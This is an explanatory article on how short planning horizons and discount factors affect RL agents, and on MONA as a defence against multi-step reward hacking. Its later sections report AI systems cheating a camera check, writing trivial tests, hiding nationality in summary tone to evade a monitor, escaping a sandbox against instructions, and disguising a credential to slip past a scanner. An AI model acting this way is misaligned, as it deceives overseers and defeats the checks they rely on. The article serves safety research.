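A short objective loses almost nothing if good actions are rewarded within a few steps, and with little data it can even produce a better policy than a longer one. It can lose most of the achievable reward if rewards arrive late, mistakes are permanent, or the agent has to give up reward now for information it can only use later.

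### One reward now or ten later

Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 now or wait 50 steps for a reward of 10. At γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6.05, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.9, it is worth about 0.05, so the agent takes the 1. The choice flips at a γ of about 0.955, where γ⁵⁰ = 0.1.

| γ | Objective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Worth now of 10 after 50 steps | Longest delay at which 10 beats 1 now |
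|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.05 | 21 steps |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.77 | 44 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 6.05 | 229 steps |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 8.60 | 766 steps |

At the flipping point, the objective horizon is only 22 steps, yet the agent is willing to wait 50 steps because the later reward is ten times as large. With discounting, a large enough reward can make up for any delay.

With a cut-off, by contrast, an agent adds up the rewards of H simulated steps, with no terminal value. If H is 50 or less, it ignores the later reward and takes the 1, even if the later reward is a million. At H = 51, the later reward counts. This is why the first Dreamer did worse without its value network.

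The loss also doesn't grow smoothly as γ falls. *POMRL* cites a classic result, called Blackwell optimality, that every task has some γ above which the best policy stays the same. In the example, the agent loses nothing when γ drops from 0.997 to 0.96, because it still waits. At 0.95 it takes the reward of 1 instead, which loses 83% of the achievable return when judged at γ = 0.99.

Researchers train many agents on a shorter objective than the one they care about. In Atari, for example, they judge agents by the undiscounted score but typically train them with a γ below 1.

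### Why a shorter objective can give a better policy

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate a model from recorded data and then solve it exactly. The task sets the discount factor used to evaluate the agent, γ_eval, while the agent computes its policy with a second discount factor, γ. The planning loss is the largest gap in any state between the real return of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy, both measured with γ_eval.

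At γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. It ignores where the action leads, so errors in the predicted next state don't affect its choice. As γ rises, the policy depends more on the predicted transitions and their errors. An agent with a high γ and little data can therefore overfit, choosing a policy that performs very well in its estimated model but worse in the real environment.

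Jiang and colleagues counted how many policies could be optimal under some set of transitions, with the rewards held fixed. When the discount factor γ is 0, there is only one, provided no two actions in the same state tie for the highest reward. The number never falls as γ rises, and near γ = 1 it is at least A^(S−2), where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

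The number of policies that could be best never falls as γ rises, and the proof uses a slower copy of the environment. Suppose a policy is best at γ = 0.9. In the slower copy, about 91% of moves fail, and the agent stays where it is and collects the same reward again. The same policy is best there at γ = 0.99, because the higher γ exactly offsets the slower pace. Any policy that could be best at the lower γ could therefore also be best at the higher one.

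The count enters a bound on the planning loss, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss ≤ R·[1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2R/(1−γ)² · √( ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / (2n) )

R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of recorded outcomes for each action in each state, and N is the number of policies that could be best at γ. The first term, the loss from short-sightedness, equals R times the difference between the two objective horizons, so it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term, the loss from the inaccurate model, grows with the square of the agent's own objective horizon and shrinks as n increases.

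If N stays fixed at its largest value, the objective horizon that minimises the bound grows with the square root of n, so doubling the horizon takes four times as much data. For ten states, two actions, R = 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this horizon reaches 10 steps at about 11,000 samples per state and action, and 100 steps at about 1.1 million.

Those sample sizes are far too pessimistic. A model built from 11,000 samples of every action would be almost exact in an environment this small, yet the bound still allows a loss of 95 out of a possible 100. The bound is mainly useful for explaining why the best γ should rise as the amount of data grows.

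The square in the second term corresponds to model error growing with the square of the horizon along rollouts. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) derives the same squared dependence for tasks with continuous states and actions, such as robot control, with 1/(1−γ) as the horizon. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 therefore cuts the weight on model error by a factor of about 25. The largest possible return also shrinks fivefold, so the weight falls only about fivefold relative to that return.

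### Experiments with scarce data

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states and had a random average reward between 0 and 1. They recorded 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions, which gives an average of 2.5 to 25 samples per state-action pair. They then solved each estimated model at 11 values of γ and evaluated the resulting policies in the true environment at γ = 0.99.

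In the environment plotted as typical, the loss first fell and then rose as γ increased. Across all environments, the best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to an objective horizon of less than three steps, although the evaluation used a horizon of about 100. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual environment.

In these environments, though, the agent has little to gain from looking ahead. Each action scatters it over half of the states, so after a few steps its position depends little on what it chose, and every state offers some immediate reward. In the plotted environment, the loss from a short objective stayed below about five points at every γ, while returns in environments of this kind were around 70 to 80. The experiment doesn't measure the loss in tasks with late rewards.

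A developer can choose γ from the data. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, solved a model estimated from two of them at each γ, and tested the resulting policy at γ_eval in a model estimated from the third. Choosing γ this way came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. The method can overrate short-sighted policies, because a model estimated from few samples looks less random than the real environment.

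They found a similar effect when the simulator was exact but computation was limited. They tested a Monte Carlo tree search planner on RockSample, in which a rover crosses a grid with good and bad rocks, can check a rock with a noisy sensor, and earns reward for collecting good ones. The planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories per decision. Episodes usually last hundreds of steps, and they tried search depths of up to 20. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories.

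*POMRL* extends the data result to agents facing a series of related tasks. Its agent gets only five samples per state and action in each task, so it combines them with the average model from earlier tasks. Over 15 closely related tasks, the best γ rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7. When the tasks had little in common, earlier data helped little, and the best γ stayed around 0.5.

The same paper tests schedules that raise γ as data accumulate. One of them, based on a version of the bound above, beat the best single γ chosen in hindsight and nearly matched an agent that used the best γ for each task. In this setting, a short objective is useful only until the model is good enough to support a longer one.

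### Little lookahead is not the same as a short objective

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked why ordinary model-free agents solve some tasks and fail on others. They built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments from standard benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of video games with generated levels) and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps. They listed every reachable state of every environment, which let them compute the best policy exactly.

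They then calculated the average reward an agent would earn if it took a given action and then acted at random until the end of the episode. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard model-free algorithm, did much better in those environments than in the others, as the table shows.

| | PPO found the best policy within 5 million steps | PPO did not |
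|---|---|---|
| Best action under random play is optimal | 80 environments | 24 environments |
| Best action under random play is not optimal | 15 environments | 36 environments |

Random play can be this informative because it samples what can happen after each action. If one corridor leads to a room full of coins and another to an empty room, even an agent that moves at random will collect more coins on average after taking the first.

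For the other environments, Laidlaw and colleagues let the agent search further before it starts acting at random. It tries every sequence of k actions, runs m random rollouts after each one, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. The effective horizon combines the two settings as k + log_A(m), where A is the number of actions. With three actions, for example, looking one step ahead with 27 rollouts per action gives an effective horizon of 4. (This has no connection to 1/(1−γ), which some papers also call an effective horizon.)

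The effective horizon is often much shorter than the episode. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. In the worst case, an environment with three actions and 50-step episodes could take more than 10²⁵ steps of interaction to solve, but PPO and DQN each solved this one in fewer than 1.5 million.

Nearly all of the 104 BRIDGE environments need only a very small k, but the random rollouts run to the end of the episode with γ = 1, so every reward counts in full. A small k therefore does not mean that a short-sighted agent could solve these environments.

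Laidlaw and colleagues give two examples that distinguish the effective horizon from the length of the objective. In the first, every correct action earns a reward of 1 immediately. In the second, the agent earns the same total, but all of it arrives at the end of the episode. The effective horizon is short in both, since random rollouts reach the end and reveal which first action is better. In the first example, an agent that counts only one step of reward still acts optimally. In the second, an agent that counts anything less than the whole episode cannot tell which action is better.

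The effective planning window more closely reflects the loss from a short objective. It is the number of steps of reward an agent must count to act optimally when it ignores all later rewards. The window was a worse predictor than the effective horizon of how many steps PPO needed to learn a task. Its rank correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.81, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 110,000, compared with 31. Ordinary agents therefore seem to benefit from rewards well outside the window.

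### Paying for information

An agent that has to gather information first accepts less reward now for a later benefit. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, tested planners on such tasks. The planners had an exact model and tracked the exact probability of each possible hidden state, so any loss came from the planning or the objective, not from model error.

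The simplest task is Tiger, a textbook problem with two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door ends the episode.

A planner with one step of lookahead compares opening a door now with listening once and then opening one. At the start, opening is worth −45 and listening first is worth −7.5, so it listens. It now assigns an 85% probability to one door being the right one, and opening that door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

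If the planner listens again and then has to open a door, there is a 74.5% chance that the two sounds agree. In that case it is 97% sure, and opening is worth about 6.7. Otherwise the sounds cancel out and opening is worth −45 again. The average value of opening is still −6.5, and the second listen subtracts 1 from the reward, so the planner opens the door after a single listen.

With two steps of lookahead, the planner can plan a third listen if the first two disagree. Listening again is then worth about +2.1 instead of −7.5. The shorter lookahead undervalued the same information because it ended before the agent could use it.

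The table compares one step of lookahead with a deeper search in four tasks. Neither planner uses a terminal value, so each optimizes only the rewards within its lookahead. In Diagnosis, the agent runs noisy tests before naming one of four conditions. In Bandit, it inspects four options before choosing one. In Tileworld, it scans a grid of 36 cells for a hidden target.

| Task | Reward for a right and a wrong final choice | Average reward, one step | Average reward, deeper search (steps) |
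|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | +10, −100 | −7.98 | +5.15 (6) |
| Diagnosis | +10, −50 | −13.48 | −2.37 (3) |
| Tileworld | +10, −50 | −48.39 | −21.47 (2) |
| Bandit | +10, +1 | +5.53 | +5.65 (2) |

The one-step planner loses 11 to 27 points in the three tasks where a wrong choice greatly reduces the reward. In Bandit, a wrong choice still earns 1, and the planner loses only about 0.1. Extra information helps most when it prevents a serious mistake that the agent can't undo.

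A few steps of lookahead are not always enough. When Cooper and Velasquez enlarged Tileworld to 64 cells, the two-step planner's success rate fell to 2.5%. In an earlier run, the planner guessed without scanning, presumably because two noisy scans could not make it confident enough to change its choice.

In that study, a planner that received an immediate bonus for reducing its uncertainty succeeded 66.5% of the time with the same two steps. The bonus partly substitutes for a longer objective, because the agent no longer has to look far enough ahead to see how the information will be useful.

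In RockSample, a planner with a short cut-off can miss much of the available reward. Collecting a good rock earns 10, collecting a bad one loses 10, each action loses 0.5, and leaving the grid earns 10 and ends the episode. On a map with 11 rocks, the two-step planner collected an average of half a good rock per episode and earned a reward of 13.6. An agent that collected every rock found more than five good ones, so the two-step planner left most of them uncollected.

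The information bonus made no difference on that map, and three steps of search took too long to compute. On a smaller map with eight rocks, the bonus raised the average reward from 11.8 to 19.6.

### Varying γ

Cooper and Velasquez also ran both planners at four values of γ, with 500 episodes per setting. The table gives success rates for the planner with the information bonus and the one that maximises reward alone.

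| γ | Diagnosis, with bonus | Diagnosis, reward only | Bandit, with bonus | Bandit, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86.4% | 88.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.95 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.99 | 97.2% | 90.2% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| 1.00 | 97.4% | 89.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% |

The planner with the bonus lost 8 to 11 percentage points in Diagnosis and about 26 in Bandit when γ fell from 1 to 0.95 or below. Nearly all of the drop came between 0.99 and 0.95. In Tiger, which has only one source of information, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ. The paper's main text describes performance as robust to γ, which is true only of Tiger among these three tasks.

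Cooper and Velasquez say the drop occurs because heavy discounting shortens the effective horizon below the number of observations the agent needs. That can't fully explain the drop at γ = 0.95, where the objective horizon is 20 steps and the agent needs only five inspections in Bandit and ten tests in Diagnosis.

A likelier cause is that each extra observation delays the final reward by a step. In Bandit, the final choice is worth about six to nine points, so a one-step delay at γ = 0.95 reduces its value by 0.3 to 0.45 points. The bonus for an inspection that is right 80% of the time is at most 0.19. At γ = 0.99 the delay reduces the value by less than 0.1, so inspecting is worthwhile again. A moderate discount can therefore discourage an agent from gathering information even when the reward is only a few steps away.

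The reward-only planner changed much less, but it looked only two or three steps ahead on these tasks and had no terminal value. Its objective was already short at γ = 1, so the test probably understates how much a low γ would hurt an agent that plans further ahead. There is even less evidence from deep agents. The value-expansion study, for example, varied γ only on pole balancing, where a mistake quickly leads to a fall.

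Lefebvre and Durand (2025) conclude in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter planning horizon might be beneficial, especially when the agent can't see the full state. Like Jiang and colleagues, they analyse the trade-off between a short-sighted objective and a policy that overfits a poor model. Cooper and Velasquez gave their agents a perfect model, which removes the risk of overfitting a poor one. When an agent has to learn its model, hidden information makes the model harder to estimate but also makes careful observation more valuable, so the best γ could be higher or lower.

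### Which tasks lose the most

An agent can lose far more from a permanent mistake than from missing a single reward. Suppose Walker earns 1 per step, and a reckless lunge earns an extra 5 now but makes it fall 20 steps later and earn nothing for the rest of the episode. At the moment of the lunge, the discounted value of the lost reward is γ²⁰/(1−γ), which is 82 at γ = 0.99, 7.2 at γ = 0.95 and 1.2 at γ = 0.9.

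At γ = 0.9 the agent therefore lunges. Lunging at the start of a 500-decision episode gains it 5 and loses it 480. With a cut-off of 20 steps or fewer and no terminal value, it would lunge for any gain, however small, much like the planners that fell over in Walker2D under early termination.

The agent loses much less from a mistake it can repair. If Walker could stand up again within ten steps, the lunge would lose only ten points of reward, and the short-sighted agent would be worse off by five. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, analyse the general case for agents with an accurate model. They identify features of a task that limit the loss from a short horizon. Some of these features depend only on the rewards, and others only on how actions change the state. Intuitively, a short-sighted agent can't lose much if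 every state offers similar rewards, or if the effects of its actions soon fade.

Delayed reward is the easiest of these problems to reduce, because a designer can add rewards for progress. Laidlaw and colleagues describe potential-based shaping, a standard method that makes rewards more frequent without changing which policy is best. They made 77 shaped versions of their grid worlds, and the effective horizon predicted fairly well how much shaping changed the number of steps PPO needed.

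An agent with a short objective can gain more from earlier rewards. Rewarding each correct action immediately, instead of at the end, means the agent has to count reward over only one step rather than the whole episode. The 12 milestone rewards in Minecraft help DreamerV3 in a similar way. But someone has to know which intermediate steps lead to the goal, as Minecraft players do for diamonds, and a badly chosen milestone would steer a short-sighted agent away from the goal, with no later reward in its objective to correct the error.

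## Would developers keep horizons short?

AI-safety researchers have a reason to want short objectives even when these reduce reward, because an agent whose objective ignores the distant future has less reason to pursue long plans that its overseers would reject. A Google DeepMind team built a training method on this idea that prevented cheating in three small tests. But developers want agents that can finish long tasks, and when such an agent misbehaved at OpenAI, the company responded with closer monitoring and further training rather than a shorter objective.

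### Why a short objective might be safer

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that take a single step from hacks that take several. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating needs only one step. A multi-step hack requires at least two actions, and no single one is enough. These hacks are harder to catch, because an early action can disable the check that would have exposed a later one. A long sequence can also lead to situations that people have never seen and can't judge.

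One of the team's tests, a grid game called Camera Dropbox, shows how this depends on the objective. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera watching the hole ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. It can cheat by blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole to collect the reward twice.

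If the honest route takes 5 steps and earns 0.95, and the cheat takes 15 steps and earns 1.85, an agent that maximizes reward over the whole episode will cheat. An agent that maximizes only the current step's reward gains nothing by blocking the camera, because that step has the same 0.01 penalty as any other.

Simulating only a few steps does not have the same effect if the planner also has a value function. A three-step planner with a value function would learn from experience that a blocked camera leads to almost 1.9 in reward. Any three-step plan that moved towards blocking the camera would then score well, and the agent would cheat without ever simulating the second box. MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC2 all have value functions, so the safety argument does not cover them, however short their rollouts. The argument fits PlaNet better, because PlaNet ignores all reward after its twelfth action.

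For objectives longer than one step, Farquhar and colleagues use a fixed limit instead of a low discount factor, because a large enough distant reward would still count under discounting. A fixed limit is simple only when it is one step long. With a limit of five steps, the agent's return depends on how it will act four steps from now, and it learns that later behaviour from rewards even further ahead.

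### Replacing the value function with an overseer

An agent that counts one step of reward is safe but often useless. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it adds an overseer's judgement to the reward for each action:

training signal = immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing its outcome. It replaces the learned value of the next state, which reflects what happened, including any cheating that succeeded.

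In Camera Dropbox, the approval comes from the value function of a policy that pushes one box into the hole and stops. If the honest route is five steps long, a step towards the hole leaves four steps and an estimated value of 0.96. A step towards blocking the camera might leave six steps and an estimated value of 0.94. Both steps carry the same immediate penalty, so the one-step agent moves towards the hole.

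Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the value under that policy. If the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. How much performance a one-step objective loses therefore depends on how well the overseer can judge single actions. Both proofs assume that the approval is an exact value function, but human judgements are not exact.

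The team also analysed what an agent could control to raise its score. For an ordinary agent, this includes every later state and reward. For a MONA agent, it is the immediate state, reward and approval, so the agent can still gain by making its current action look better than it is.

### Three tests

In the main comparisons, both training methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later reward affected the training of earlier actions. Two of the tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, in two-step episodes.

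In the first of these, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests.

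In the other language-model test, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always matched the correct answer and cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The agent earned 1 for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

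The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored much higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because it hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationality and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

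The monitor had little effect. In one run the team accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The Camera Dropbox experiments used longer episodes, of up to 50 steps, and varied the objective horizon directly. The one-step agent did not cheat. Cheating became more common as the horizon grew, and it began at longer horizons when the camera was harder to block. The team also started one agent from a policy that always cheated. MONA removed the cheating in about as many training steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch, so it can work even when an agent has already learned to cheat.

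### What MONA gives up

The reward missing in these tests came from cheating, so the lower measured reward is not a real loss. For the same reason, the tests can't show how much MONA would lower performance on a task where cheating can't increase reward.

Agents trained with MONA are expected to miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have given it low approval, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it.

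Camera Dropbox gives a small example of how poor approval affects an agent. When the team added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer objective horizon to do the task well. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. A developer with a weak overseer would therefore have to lengthen the objective horizon or accept a less capable agent.

A longer horizon does not always improve performance. In one small example from the paper, an agent that counts one step of reward ends with a total of 91, while an agent that counts two steps ends with −91, because the path that looks better over two steps turns out worse over three. Only an agent that counts the whole episode is sure to do best.

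Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems. They advise developers to watch for reward hacking and fix it case by case until agents become too capable for this to work. In an accompanying blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah hope a coalition will support agents that are good enough rather than as strong as possible, but they call this a gamble.

### Replication and criticism

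Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original result and then replaced the exact approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers produced the learned approval by estimating how likely an action was to be intended behaviour and how likely it was to be cheating.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cheated | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
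| Agent did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data the original team released, so they confirm what that team recorded but don't replicate the experiment. The last column is the best of Heath's own runs, which mostly used a single random seed and had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the zero in that column is weak evidence of safety. One of the classifiers also has to learn from examples of cheating, which an overseer who can't recognise cheating would not have.

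Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI-safety research, raised a more basic doubt with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper. Filan argued that trivial tests are still correct, so they should earn full marks in the programming task even when the agent counts only one step of reward. Lindner answered that the grading model probably favoured thorough tests without being told to, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. He added that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA therefore protects against cheating only if the overseer rates the preparation for a cheat slightly below honest work, though the overseer need not understand the cheat.

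Filan also raised an objection that the researcher Richard Ngo published in 2020. An overseer who judges an action has to predict where it leads, and may be wrong. If an AI system writes the opening paragraph of a book, the overseer may approve it in the expectation of a bestseller, without realising that the finished book will be propaganda for AI. The approval would then reward the first step of a long, harmful plan. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does not guarantee protection against this. It removes a reward for multi-step cheating, but a model may have picked up long-term goals in some other way.

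The approval also has to stay independent of real outcomes, which rules out the easiest way to automate it. In the loan test, the team had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the summary's tone. A prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would bet on a high reward. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the real outcome before approving recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

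### What developers do

A reader of the blog post asked why companies had not adopted MONA if it worked. One author declined to speculate about companies, but replied that most developers would not want MONA yet because it usually lowers measured reward and there was little serious reward hacking at the time.

That was in early 2025, and developers have since reported more serious cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught.

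In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest rules asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. The result was valuable, since several later record entries built on the model's method.

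In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential to recover other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running. The MONA paper had described a similar hypothetical 18 months earlier, in which an agent learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step training would give an agent no reason to learn such a trick.

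OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. None of these measures limits how long the model works.

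When its model misbehaved over multiple steps, OpenAI chose to supervise long tasks more closely instead of giving them up. The incidents do not show that a long objective caused the behaviour, because OpenAI gives no discount factor and does not explain how reward was spread over the model's training runs.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind and is a co-author of MONA, thinks that training horizons already have a natural limit. Speaking for himself in an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers might train agents on tasks of a week or a month at most. He expects such agents to learn to grab reward within that period, which he considers very different from the long-range ambitions that would lead an AI system to seek power over people. However, he can't rule out that habits learned on short tasks will carry over to longer ones.

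A week is a long planning horizon, though it is short compared with a plan to take over the world. An agent that acts once a minute takes about 10,000 actions in a week, while MONA's objective covers one. The sandbox escape took an hour, well within a one-week horizon.

Shah also doubts that public promises by AI companies bind them. Research changes quickly, and he believes a company that wants to drop a promise will find a way. He recalls that Anthropic's safety policy at first used the word "commit" freely and later softened it, a change he approves of. A promise to keep objective horizons short would probably be no stronger, and it would be hard to check because the horizon is a training setting that outsiders can't determine from the finished model. Shah prefers outside evaluators with real access to the company, but they could check the horizon only if they could see the training itself.

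### A long task is not a long objective

People discussing long-running agents often refer to the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't describe how the model was trained or how far ahead it looks.

An agent's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, does not determine the horizon of its training objective, or vice versa. Suppose a task takes a programmer four hours and an agent 60 actions. An agent trained with MONA could complete it if each action looked sensible to the overseer, even though its objective covered only one action at a time. An agent trained on the reward for the whole task could still fail because it makes too many mistakes. A rising time horizon is therefore evidence that models can do longer work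 and that developers have reason to want it, but it does not measure 1/(1−γ) or H.

### A proposal to ban some long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues that governments should not leave this choice to developers. An agent that could gain more over the long run if nobody interfered has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. The article applies this reasoning to all "long-term planning agents", whether or not they were trained with reinforcement learning.

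Cohen and colleagues argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent, because an agent with a reason to deceive its testers may behave well until testing ends. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build such agents and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

OpenAI's experience is relevant to the claim about testing, although the company did not present it as a reply. Its tests before deployment did miss important failures, which monitored use then revealed, partly because the model openly described its attempts to get around the scanner. OpenAI concludes that developers should release models gradually, watch them closely and be ready to withdraw them. But Cohen and colleagues fear an agent capable enough to hide its intentions, and a model that explains its own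 rule-breaking is poor evidence about such an agent.

Shah's view of training length suggests another objection. If a week of training produces agents that care only about that week, a ban on long-term planners might not cover the agents companies build unless regulators set the limit very low. A legal definition would also have to refer to the agent's objective, because a rule that limited the number of simulated steps would permit TD-MPC2, despite its long objective, and ban a harmless planner that simulates 50 steps and ignores everything after them.

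### From simulated robots to language models

Results from games and simulated robots apply only partly to language-model agents. Most of these agents do not run rollouts through a separate world model, so findings about the best H mostly don't apply to them. Findings about the objective should transfer better, because they depend on when rewards arrive and whether mistakes are permanent. Language-model agents often work on tasks where the only clear reward comes at the end, such as when a program finally runs. A short objective hurts performance most on these tasks, unless an overseer rewards the steps in between.

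Unlike a simulated robot, a language model has learned from human text how people carry out long projects, so it may plan sensibly even if its later training rewards only one step at a time. A short objective could therefore hurt its performance less than it hurts performance on Walker. But this knowledge also weakens the safety argument, because the model may follow a long plan from that text that its training never rewarded.

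Step size also matters, because a language model's step can be one click or a whole program, and a one-step objective leaves much more room for cheating within a program than within a click. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the overseer can still evaluate accurately.

To measure how much short horizons reduce performance, researchers could train the same language model on ordinary long tasks, some of which can be cheated for extra reward, with the same overseer and the same amount of computation. One version would learn from the reward for the whole task, another from the reward over a few steps, and a third from the reward for a single step plus approval. Independent checks would then score the finished work. Neither MONA nor Heath's extension makes this comparison, since MONA's language-model tasks last two steps and Heath's agent moves boxes on a grid. When a reader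 of the blog post asked for experiments on tasks that weren't chosen for their cheats, a co-author agreed that they were needed. The team had tried more realistic settings but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models, and its core members have since moved to other projects.
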